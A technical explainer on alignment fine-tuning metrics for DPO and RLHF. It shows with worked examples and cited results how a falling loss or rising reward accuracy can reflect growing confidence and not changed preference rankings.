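# Telling real behavioral change from confidence inflation in alignment fine-tuning metrics

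## What the training metrics measure and what counts as a changed decision

Alignment fine-tuning trains an already fluent language model to be more helpful or safer. For a prompt $x$, the model assigns each response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Fine-tuning shifts these probabilities. Developers track training with a few logged numbers, mainly a loss that should fall and a reward that should rise.

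Training losses and scores can both improve for reasons that have little to do with what the model chooses. If a model already picks the better of two answers before training and picks it with more confidence afterwards, most training losses fall. If it gives the same advice at greater length, its score rises when the scorer favors long answers. *Confidence inflation* is an improvement that comes only from more extreme probabilities or scores, while the decisions stay the same. Separating it from real change requires knowing what goes into each metric, which depends on the training method.

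### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Its loss is the average negative log-probability of the example's tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $T$ for the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it. The prompt's own tokens do not count. Trainers mask them, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, so that the model learns to answer and not to write user queries. Already here the loss can fall without any new choice. If the model gave the example's next token a probability of 60% and now gives it 90%, that token's loss drops from 0.51 to 0.11, and the token was the model's first choice all along.

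Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from comparisons. In the standard recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out, developers begin with SFT, sample two responses to each prompt and ask people which is better. The result is a set of *preference pairs*, each with a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). A second network, the *reward model*, then learns to give every response a single score $r(x,y)$ that predicts those choices. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

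$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. It is 50% when the two scores are equal, 73% when $y_w$ scores one point higher and 88% when it scores two points higher. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The reward model's training loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the gap, averaged over pairs.

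In the last phase of RLHF a reinforcement-learning algorithm has the language model write answers and pushes it toward the high-scoring ones, at a price for drifting away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and sampled answers, KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

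Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. The derivation runs backwards from the RLHF objective. For any reward function $r$, the best possible model has the form $\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

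$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and far too expensive to calculate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

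Here $\rho(y)$ is the tuned model's probability for response $y$ divided by the reference model's, and the average is now over preference pairs from a fixed dataset. The terms $\beta\log\rho(y_w)$ and $\beta\log\rho(y_l)$ are called *implicit rewards*.

### What the log contains

The difference between the two rewards is the *reward margin*, $m$. The loss on one pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A DPO run starts with the tuned model identical to the reference model, so every pair begins at a margin of zero, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains. The initial loss is therefore $\log 2$, or 0.693. A positive margin means only that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has risen since the start.

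People who train with TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library, see several metrics in the log. *DPO Trainer*, the library's documentation page for the method, lists the average loss, the average implicit reward of the chosen and of the rejected responses, the average margin, and *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. At the first step, all margins are zero, so reward accuracy carries no information. A later reading of 80% means that in four pairs out of five, the chosen response has become more probable relative to the rejected one than it was at the start, though the model may still give the rejected response the higher probability in those pairs.

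You also can't tell from the margin which response's probability changed. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that the loss constrains only the relative margin, so two models can improve it equally while redistributing probability in very different ways. According to Hugging Face, the margin typically widens because the rejected response becomes less likely.

Trainers log different metrics in the reinforcement-learning phase of RLHF because there are no pairs to compare. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, which documents proximal policy optimization, the classic algorithm for this phase, lists the mean score from the reward model, the KL divergence from the reference model, and the score minus the KL penalty. According to the page, this last figure "should keep going up" if training works. For GRPO, a newer algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them against one another,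 Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the average reward and its spread, the KL divergence, and the average length of the answers. The average length is useful because a reward that rises in step with it is suspect.

KL divergence is the number here that sounds most like a measure of behavioral change. Its definition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

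and trainers estimate it by sampling answers from the tuned model and averaging the difference in log-probability. It measures how much probability has moved, whatever the effect on choices. Suppose the reference model gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and training changes them to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The divergence is 0.20 and the top option is the same as before. Now let 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 become 0.36, 0.39 and 0.25. The divergence is 0.004, about a fiftieth as large, and the top option has changed.

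### Three levels of decision

A *decision* is what the model picks or does in response to a prompt. One can look for it at three levels, and much confusion about fine-tuning results comes from using evidence from one level to support a claim about another.

The lowest level is the ranking of two fixed responses. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define *ranking accuracy* as the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. This is easy to confuse with reward accuracy, but the two metrics can disagree on the same pair. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −110. After some DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$, these become −118 and −113. The implicit rewards are +0.2 and −0.3, the margin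 is +0.5, the loss on the pair has dropped from 0.693 to 0.474, and reward accuracy counts the pair as correct. Yet the model still gives the rejected response about 150 times the probability of the chosen one, down from about 22,000 times. To reverse the ranking, the margin would have to exceed 1.0, which means a loss below 0.313 on this pair.

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the sign of the margin as DPO's implicit decision, which is the natural choice for analyzing the loss. They also state that a higher ratio relative to the reference model does not establish a higher probability for the chosen response or better generated answers. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because users receive text sampled from the model, not from its ratio to a reference model, but they do not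 recommend it as a measure of quality either. In their experiments, DPO rarely flipped a ranking, even as the loss kept falling.

The middle level is the most probable option. This could be the most likely of four multiple-choice answers, the more likely of refusing or complying with a request, or the most likely token at a given position. This is the decision that matters at temperature zero, where the model always emits its most probable token.

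The third level is the behavior of sampled answers. Most deployed systems sample from the model's probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely option, so the decision becomes a rate. Suppose a model refuses a certain dangerous request with probability 55% before safety training and 95% after. "Refuse" is the top option in both cases, so behavior at temperature zero is unchanged. But among a hundred sampled answers, compliance falls from about 45 to about 5, which is a real change in behavior for any product that samples. Whether a rise in confidence changes behavior therefore depends partly on how the model is run, and anyone reporting a result should say which setting they mean.

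The opposite mismatch is more common with preference data. A response with a log-probability of −118 has about one chance in $10^{51}$ of being sampled. Re-ranking two such responses affects users only if the change carries over to the text the model does generate. Often the model being trained generated neither response. Lambert reports that for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

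Developers usually test the third level with a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a human or machine judge prefers the tuned model's generated answer to a comparison model's. Chen and colleagues tracked it through a DPO run on Pythia 2.8B, a small research model. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. Later, as the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still declining. This result from one small model and one dataset is little evidence of how often the two measures diverge in current systems, but it shows that neither can be reliably inferred from the other.

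### The same decisions at a lower loss

The central problem fits into five preference pairs. Suppose a model gives the first four a margin of +0.5 and the fifth a margin of −0.5. It sides with the labels on four pairs out of five, and the mean loss is

$$\frac{4\log(1+e^{-0.5})+\log(1+e^{0.5})}{5}=0.574.$$

If every margin grows to 1.386 in size and keeps its sign, the mean loss falls to 0.500 and the average margin rises from 0.30 to 0.83. This would look like a healthy run on a dashboard, but the model's preference still matches the labels on the same four pairs and not on the fifth.

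Increasing the margins further raises the loss again. The table gives the mean loss for several margin sizes, with a second column for when all five pairs have the right sign.

| Size of every margin | Implied confidence $\sigma(m)$ | Mean loss, four of five right | Mean loss, all five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.574 | 0.474 |
| 1.386 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.527 | 0.127 |
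| 3 | 95% | 0.649 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.007 | 0.007 |

The loss stops falling and starts rising when confidence equals accuracy. A small increase in the common size $m$ lowers the loss on each of the four right pairs at a rate of $1-\sigma(m)$ and raises it on the wrong one at a rate of $\sigma(m)$. The two effects balance when $4(1-\sigma(m))=\sigma(m)$, that is, at $\sigma(m)=0.8$. Beyond that point, the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy, and increasing $m$ adds more loss on the wrong pair than it removes on the four right ones. Wills and colleagues give the general rule that if a fraction $\eta$ of people prefer one response, the margin that minimizes the expected loss is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. For $\eta=0.8$, that is $\log 4$, or about 1.386.

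The first stretch, from 0.5 to 1.386, brought the model's confidence into line with how often it is right. That has some value for anyone who uses the confidence, but none of the model's decisions changed.

How much, then, does a low loss guarantee about decisions? Wills and colleagues restate a classical result for this setting. Write $L$ for the expected loss and $L^*$ for the lowest value any predictor could reach, and let $P$ and $P^*$ be the corresponding accuracies of the margin's sign. Then

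$$P^*-P\le\sqrt{2\,(L-L^*)}.$$

A loss close enough to the optimum forces accuracy close to its optimum, but the inequality is loose at ordinary distances. If the five pairs are treated as a population in which people agree with the model's pick 80% of the time, the excess loss at a margin of 0.5 is 0.074. The bound then allows accuracy to be up to 38 percentage points below the best attainable, although the true shortfall is zero. Guaranteeing accuracy within five points of the best would require an excess of at most 0.00125, and in practice nobody knows $L^*$ to that precision.

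The last column of the table is more worrying because every pair has the right sign. There is then no turning point, and stretching alone can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) traces this to the slope of the DPO loss, which is negative at every finite margin, so the push to widen a pair's margin never stops. The paper concludes that training drives margins toward infinity and that, if the model's knowledge stays the same, its confidence becomes less and less accurate. This is correct for a single pair, but when similar pairs have conflicting labels, the average loss has a finite optimum, as in the third column. Training sets seldom contain such conflicts in a usable form. Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of preference datasets have a single rater per pair or release only the majority's verdict. Each pair therefore appears with one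 label, and a large enough model can fit them all. The turning point then shows up only in the loss on held-out pairs. One known remedy is to change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims at a fixed margin instead of an ever wider one.

None of this is unique to DPO. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) compared 33 preference-training methods and found that ten, including DPO, reduce to the same objective. Many of the others are also functions of a single margin, and multiplying all margins by a positive constant never changes which response scores higher. Scaling up a reward model's scores likewise leaves its ranking of every pair unchanged.

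In DPO, widening the margins can change which response the tuned model ranks higher, even if all five margins keep their signs. This is because the margins are relative to the reference model, and widening them changes the tuned model's own probabilities. The pair from the previous section, with log-probabilities of −118 and −113, had a margin of 0.5 and needed 1.0 to change its ranking, so widening the margin to 1.386 would change it. Reward accuracy can therefore stay constant while rankings change, and it can also rise without any ranking changing. The averages in a log can't show whether rankings changed. Checking that requires the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair under both models.

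An improved number may reflect any of four things, usually in some mixture:

- Decisions changed. A *flip* is a decision or ranking that differs between the reference model and the tuned model on the same item. Flips go in both directions, and a net gain of ten can hide thirty improvements and twenty losses.
- Probability moved toward the preferred response but not far enough to turn the ranking over. Such a *sub-threshold shift* is real movement, and more training might complete it, but on that pair the model's ranking is still the wrong one.
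- Confidence grew in decisions the model was already making. When training concentrates probability on outputs the model already favored, the usual name is *sharpening*. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO encourages overconfidence because it fits the probability that people prefer a response and not the probability of the response itself.
- Length or style changed. This can be what the developers wanted, since Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style. It can also raise a score while the substance of the answers stays the same. Length affects fixed pairs too: chosen responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, which drags ranking accuracy down for reasons unrelated to quality.

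## Splitting a falling DPO loss into changed rankings and wider margins

For each pair, the trainer calculates the log-probabilities of both responses under both models, but it reports only averages. Anyone who saves these four numbers for a fixed set of pairs can work out how much of a falling loss comes from changed rankings.

It helps to write each model's ranking as a log-ratio:

$$\Delta_{\text{ref}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad \Delta_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}.$$

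A model ranks a pair correctly (that is, as labeled) when its log-ratio is positive. The reward margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log-ratio from the reference model, $m=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$.

### The four cells

The split requires about a thousand preference pairs, held out before training begins. After training, both models score these pairs with the same prompt template and length cutoff, because a difference in either would itself change the log-probabilities. The signs of the two log-ratios place each pair in one of four cells: stayed right, stayed wrong, turned right or turned wrong. The results for each cell include the number of pairs, the mean margin and the mean loss. Every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693, so the final values are enough to calculate the changes.

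Here is an invented run with $\beta=0.1$:

| Cell | Pairs | Mean margin | Mean loss | Share of total loss drop | Pairs with positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 440 | +0.40 | 0.55 | 59% | 335 |
| Stayed wrong | 495 | +0.20 | 0.62 | 34% | 335 |
| Turned right | 45 | +0.60 | 0.45 | 10% | 45 |
| Turned wrong | 20 | −0.25 | 0.85 | −3% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | +0.30 | 0.586 | 100% | 715 |

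The loss fell by 0.107, and 93% of that drop came from pairs the model ranks the same way as before. Ranking accuracy rose from 46.0% to 48.5%. The training log would show a reward accuracy of 71.5%.

The margin's sign adds no information for pairs that flipped, since turning right requires a positive margin and turning wrong requires a negative one. It is informative for pairs that didn't flip. If a pair stayed right, a positive margin means the model became more confident in a ranking it already had. If a pair stayed wrong, a positive margin is a sub-threshold shift, and $m$ divided by $-\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ gives the share of the distance to the threshold covered. The example pair in the previous section, whose log-ratio went from −10 to −5, had covered half.

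The net gain of 25 pairs has a standard error of about $\sqrt{45+20}\approx 8$, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the gain would be 5 with a standard error of 3.6, too small to distinguish from chance. Pairs with log-ratios very close to zero can also flip because of rounding error. Scoring the reference model twice with different batch sizes shows how many such flips to expect.

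### How often DPO flips a ranking

Chen and colleagues introduced the split between changed rankings and wider margins. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO, using three random seeds each, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The two smaller models went through the data five times and Llama 2 once. The researchers tracked a random sample of 1,000 training pairs during training, grouping them by whether the reference model and the current model each ranked them correctly.

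The loss fell and the margin grew in every cell except the one for pairs that went from correctly ranked to misranked. In the Pythia run that the paper presents in most detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs had become correctly ranked by the time the validation loss reached its minimum, even though rankings should be easiest to flip on training data. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that point, when the model was already overfitting.

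The same paper measured released models on samples of a thousand pairs per dataset. Two of them have published pre-DPO versions for comparison. On Alpaca Farm, a validation set with four human votes per pair, Zephyr 7B ranked 41.5% of pairs correctly before DPO and 42.1% after. Tulu 2 7B went from 41.9% to 42.1%. On the HH-RLHF test set, Zephyr gained 0.3 points and Tulu lost 0.6. The net change was therefore at most six pairs in a thousand, though more pairs may have changed ranking in opposite directions and cancelled out.

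The greater length of chosen responses explains much of why accuracies fall below 50%, the level expected from guessing. When Chen and colleagues divided each response's log-probability by its length, Zephyr's accuracy on Alpaca Farm rose to 54%. They caution that length-normalized accuracy may mean little in practice, because it is unclear how to sample text from length-normalized probabilities. Filling in the four cells both with and without normalization is still worthwhile, because a flip that appears only without it may come from a change in the probability the model assigns to long answers.

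They also compared the released models with an ideal. If training minimized the DPO loss perfectly and the labels recorded the true share $\eta$ of people who prefer the chosen response, the final model's log-ratio would be

$$\Delta^*=\Delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The *idealized ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs for which $\Delta^*$ is positive. The researchers estimated $\eta$ from the four votes and calculated this accuracy for five values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10.

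| Model | Measured ranking accuracy | Idealized: lowest / median / highest |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90% / 99% / 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91% / 99% / 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91% / 99% / 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67% / 93% / 100% |

The idealized column is hard to reconcile with the formula. At $\beta=10$, a three-to-one vote adds only 0.11 to the log-ratio, and a unanimous vote adds 0.69, given the small constant used to avoid dividing by zero. Going from 41.5% to 90% with such small corrections would require nearly half of all pairs to have a reference log-ratio between −0.69 and 0, but the log-probabilities of whole responses often differ by tens. The length-normalized figures (54% measured, 98% median ideal for Zephyr) are easier to believe because log-ratios per token are small. The gap between measured and ideal figures may also exist partly because these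 models never trained on data like Alpaca Farm's. The before-and-after figures are better evidence that rankings barely moved.

It is unclear how far this carries over to newer models. Chen and colleagues name the single training dataset as a limitation of their flip experiments. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports much higher ranking accuracies for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, between 65% and 82% after DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labeled preferences. But without the reference models' accuracies on the same pairs, we can't tell how many rankings DPO changed. The paper also treats the sign of a length-normalized score as equivalent to ordinary ranking accuracy, but the two can differ when responses have different lengths. For example, a chosen response of 200 tokens with a log-probability of −180 scores higher than a rejected one of 100 tokens with −110 on the per-token average,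 but lower on the total.

Their results also support the earlier warning that ranking accuracy does not measure quality. On RM-Bench, a test of subtle preferences, the DPO-trained Mistral base model ranked 89.8% of pairs correctly when the better answer also had the better style, but 18.7% when the better answer had the worse style.

### The loss at which a ranking turns

Why can the loss fall so far without flips? Chen and colleagues derive the exact loss that each pair must reach. Let $c=-\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model's log-ratio in favor of the rejected response. The loss on the pair is then

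$$\mathcal{L}=\log\big(1+e^{-\beta(\Delta_\theta+c)}\big).$$

The tuned model ranks the pair correctly when $\Delta_\theta\ge 0$ (the paper counts a tie as correct). Because the loss falls steadily as $\Delta_\theta$ rises, this is the same as requiring the loss to be no higher than its value at $\Delta_\theta=0$:

$$\mathcal{L}\le\log\big(1+e^{-\beta c}\big)=-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

The table works this out for $\beta=0.1$. Its last column comes from the formula for $\Delta^*$, which is positive only if $\eta>\sigma(\beta c)$.

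| Reference log-ratio for the rejected response, $c$ | Loss at which the ranking turns | Share of people who must prefer the chosen response for the ideal model to rank it first |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.313 | 27% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.474 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73% |
| 30 | 0.049 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

A pair with $c=10$ must lose more than half of its initial loss before the model ranks it correctly, and a pair with $c=30$ must lose 93% of it. A pair with $c=-10$, which the reference model already ranks correctly, stays correctly ranked until its loss rises above 1.313. At a loss of 0.4, a pair with $c=5$ is ranked correctly and a pair with $c=10$ is not, so no average of the losses can show this difference.

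The loss at which a pair's ranking flips also depends on $\beta$. A pair with $c=10$ flips at a loss of 0.644 when $\beta=0.01$ and at 0.00005 when $\beta=1$, even though its log-ratio has to rise by ten in both cases. Comparing losses between runs with different values of $\beta$ therefore doesn't show which run changed more rankings.

Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can make correction "virtually impossible". The theorem is weaker than that, because it only relates a pair's loss to its ranking at a given moment and doesn't address whether training can reach the loss needed to correct the ranking. The experiments show that training usually stops before reaching that loss. In their plots, the pairs that the best checkpoint ranked correctly were mostly those that the reference model had also ranked correctly.

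One pass with the reference model gives $c$ for every pair, which identifies the hard pairs before training starts. In HH-RLHF, the hard pairs were much longer than the easy ones. Where a dataset records several votes per pair, the last column of the table distinguishes two reasons for a pair to stay misranked. If $\eta$ is above the listed share, training stopped before reaching its optimum. If $\eta$ is below it, the optimum itself ranks the rejected response first because the penalty for leaving the reference model outweighs a divided vote, so training longer toward that optimum would not flip the pair.

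### What reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can support

Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy disagree when the margin lies between 0 and $\beta c$. If $c$ is positive, such a margin counts as correct for reward accuracy but wrong for ranking accuracy. If $c$ is negative, it counts as wrong for reward accuracy but correct for ranking accuracy, because the model has moved away from the label but still ranks the chosen response first.

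Such cases are common. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the rankings by implicit reward and by likelihood agreed on only about half of pairs after DPO. In the invented run above, they agree on 560 of 1,000 pairs.

High reward accuracy on held-out pairs is good evidence that the model learned something about the labels that carries over to new pairs. It is also the right metric for using the implicit reward to score other models' answers. It does not support the claim that the model now prefers the chosen responses. Ranking accuracy does, but only for the two texts in each pair, and Chen and colleagues found that even ranking accuracy can diverge from the win rate of generated answers.

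### When a loss near its optimum still leaves errors

Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, for a broad class of models, the loss can get arbitrarily close to its best achievable value without reducing the ranking error at all. Their ranking error is based on the scores that enter the loss. In DPO these are implicit rewards, so the theorem is about reward accuracy.

The proof needs only one pair of responses. Assume that no model in the class can score them more than 0.01 apart. A model that scores everything equally has a loss of 0.693 on the pair, and the best model in the class has a loss of 0.688. The equal-scoring model is within 0.005 of the optimum, yet it does not rank the right response first. As the 0.01 limit shrinks toward zero, so does the difference in loss, but the error stays at 100%. The error is a tie, which the definition treats as a choice of one response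 and counts as a mistake when the label favors the other. In DPO, the equal-scoring model is the reference model, where training starts.

This is compatible with the bound that Wills and colleagues restate, under which near-optimal loss guarantees near-optimal accuracy. Their optimum is the best loss of any predictor, which is zero for a pair with a certain label. Mohri and Zhong instead use the best loss within a restricted class of predictors, which is far from zero for this pair.

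Their abstract goes further and states that minimizing the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. This is false for rankings by the DPO margin. Any pair with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least 0.693, so with a mean loss of 0.07, at most about 10% of pairs can have the wrong sign. The claim fits rankings by likelihood better. As the previous table implies, a pair with $c=50$ can have a loss of 0.01 at $\beta=0.1$ and still be ranked wrongly by likelihood.

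The conclusion then depends on whether there are pairs that real language models cannot separate. Mohri and Zhong argue that there are, because neural networks are continuous and near-synonyms get similar scores. But they also prove that, for a finite set of pairs with consistent labels, a model that can order all of them and scale its outputs without limit will reach zero ranking error as its loss goes to zero. The two theorems can't both apply to one class of models. If a model separates a pair at all, scaling up its outputs can push the difference past 0.01, which contradicts the assumption that it stays below 0.01.

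A large network trained for a long time on a fixed dataset resembles the second case, while a short run, or one that adjusts only a small set of added weights, is closer to the first. This fits the Pythia runs, where ranking accuracy improved only after the validation loss had started rising. When the finite set in question is the training set, neither theorem covers held-out pairs.

With a *restricted* model class, DPO can make a ranking worse as well as leave errors in place. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a model with one parameter $\theta$ that assigns them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The model can't represent the true order because it always ranks the third response in the middle. The result depended on the mix of pairs in the data. When 50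 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, DPO gave the second response, which is the best, a probability of 0.21, the lowest of the three. With ten comparisons of each pair, it gave that response 0.48, the highest. Real models have billions of parameters, so the example shows that reversal is possible but not how often it happens.

### Where a negative target comes from

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate the trouble in the reference model. The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta-\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}})$, which is the loss for a model that has to beat a target of $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. When the reference model misranks the pair, that target is negative. Yang and colleagues show that as $\beta$ goes to infinity, the loss divided by $\beta$ approaches

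$$\max(0,\;\Delta_{\text{ref}}-\Delta_\theta),$$

which is zero as soon as the tuned model improves on the reference model by any amount. With $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-30$, a log-ratio of −29.9 would be good enough. They call the region where $\Delta_\theta$ is above $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ but still below zero the "undesirable solution space". It is the same region as the sub-threshold shifts in the four-cell table, where 335 of the pairs that stayed wrong lie.

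The limit exaggerates the problem at ordinary settings. In training, the gradient that raises a pair's log-ratio is weighted by $1-\sigma(m)$, which starts at 0.5 for every pair, however badly the reference model ranks it. At $\beta=0.1$ and $c=30$, the weight has fallen to 0.047, about a tenth of its starting value, by the time the ranking is about to flip, but the gradient still moves the pair toward the correct ranking. Yuan and colleagues call this fading "premature satisfaction" and give an example with $\beta=1$, where a pair whose log-ratio has risen from −3 to −1 has a weight of only 0.119. The weight depends only on the margin, so a misranked pair and a correctly ranked pair with the same margin get the same weight. Deng and colleagues object to this because it spends training effort on pairs that are already ranked correctly.

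Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if

$$\Delta_{\text{ref}}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

for every pair, where $r$ is the true reward. This does not follow. Under the Bradley-Terry formula the reward difference equals $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, so the inequality is just the condition for $\Delta^*$ to be positive. When it fails, the RLHF optimum ranks the rejected response first, and so does the DPO optimum. Take $c=30$, $\beta=0.1$ and a reward difference of $\log 4$, which corresponds to 80% of people preferring the chosen response. Both methods then arrive at a log-ratio of −16.1. Chen and colleagues had derived this shared optimum without any condition on its sign. What the inequality does determine is whether reaching that optimum would correct the ranking, which is a useful thing to know about a pair.

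The two methods can still produce different results on real data. With one label per pair, DPO has no finite optimum, while an RLHF reward model trained on many pairs may assign a moderate difference in reward between the two responses. The methods' results differ because of the labels and the training, whether or not the inequality holds.

### What enforced margins repair

As a remedy, several of these papers propose requiring the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by some minimum amount. Mohri and Zhong show that if every model in the class separates every pair of responses by at least $\gamma$, then the excess ranking error is at most the excess loss divided by $\beta\gamma$ (when the class contains the best predictor). They then explain that this requirement is too strong, because if a continuous network prefers one response for some prompts and the other for different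 prompts, its score difference must pass through zero somewhere in between.

The practical version builds the margin into the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$. The guarantee for this loss has an extra term, the approximation gap, for models that cannot reach the margin. For the pair that no model can separate by more than 0.01, this gap is close to 1, so the new bound still allows an error of 100%. The margin in the loss therefore doesn't solve the problem that motivated it, and the paper's claim that a margin is necessary and sufficient holds only for the strict version, which neural networks can't satisfy.

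In the same paper's small experiment on 100 pairs of near-synonymous responses, ordinary DPO stalled at a loss of 0.170 with an average margin of about 1.7. The paper's own method, SA-DPO, which requires smaller margins for similar responses, reached 0.003 with an average margin of about 6.3. Both average margins are positive, and the lower loss reflects far greater confidence about pairs that barely differ in meaning, though the paper presents it as stable convergence. Better evidence of changed rankings comes from UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B, where accuracy on the most ambiguous fifth of test pairs was 59% with DPO and 70% with SA-DPO, averaged over five runs.

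Yang and colleagues add a margin of $\gamma\,[1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)]$ and prove that a large enough $\gamma$ makes the optimal model rank every training pair correctly. For a whole response, the reciprocal is about $10^{52}$ at a log-probability of −120 and about $10^{9}$ at −20, so no single $\gamma$ gives sensible margins for both. The proof that the method approximates its target also assumes that these probabilities stay above a floor, and the error bound grows with the inverse square of that floor. A workable version therefore has to use something other than full-response probabilities.

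Their second method, E-CPOC, avoids the reciprocals. It replaces a negative target with a small positive one and barely changes targets well above zero. As the minimum margin goes to zero and the switch between these two cases becomes sharp, E-CPOC approaches HyPO, a method from Yuan and colleagues that replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ in the DPO loss with $\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ref}})$.

HyPO makes the loss easier to interpret on pairs that the reference model misranks. The loss on these pairs becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)$, so the model ranks a pair correctly exactly when its loss is below 0.693. A pair with $c=30$ starts at a loss of 3.05, compared with 0.693 under DPO, and its gradient weight when the ranking flips is 0.5 instead of 0.047. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of UltraFeedback training pairs had a negative $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ even when the reference model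 had already been trained with SimPO, a preference-training method that doesn't use a reference model.

A stronger push helps only if the ranking should change. Some of these pairs are mislabeled. Others look misranked on total log-probabilities only because the chosen response is longer, and forcing them to flip trains the model to favor long answers. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, start from the problem of wrong labels and do nearly the reverse of HyPO. They raise the required margin on pairs the model already separates clearly and lower it on ambiguous pairs, which they regard as likely noise. Deng and colleagues instead raise it on misranked pairs and drop it to zero on pairs the model ranks comfortably.

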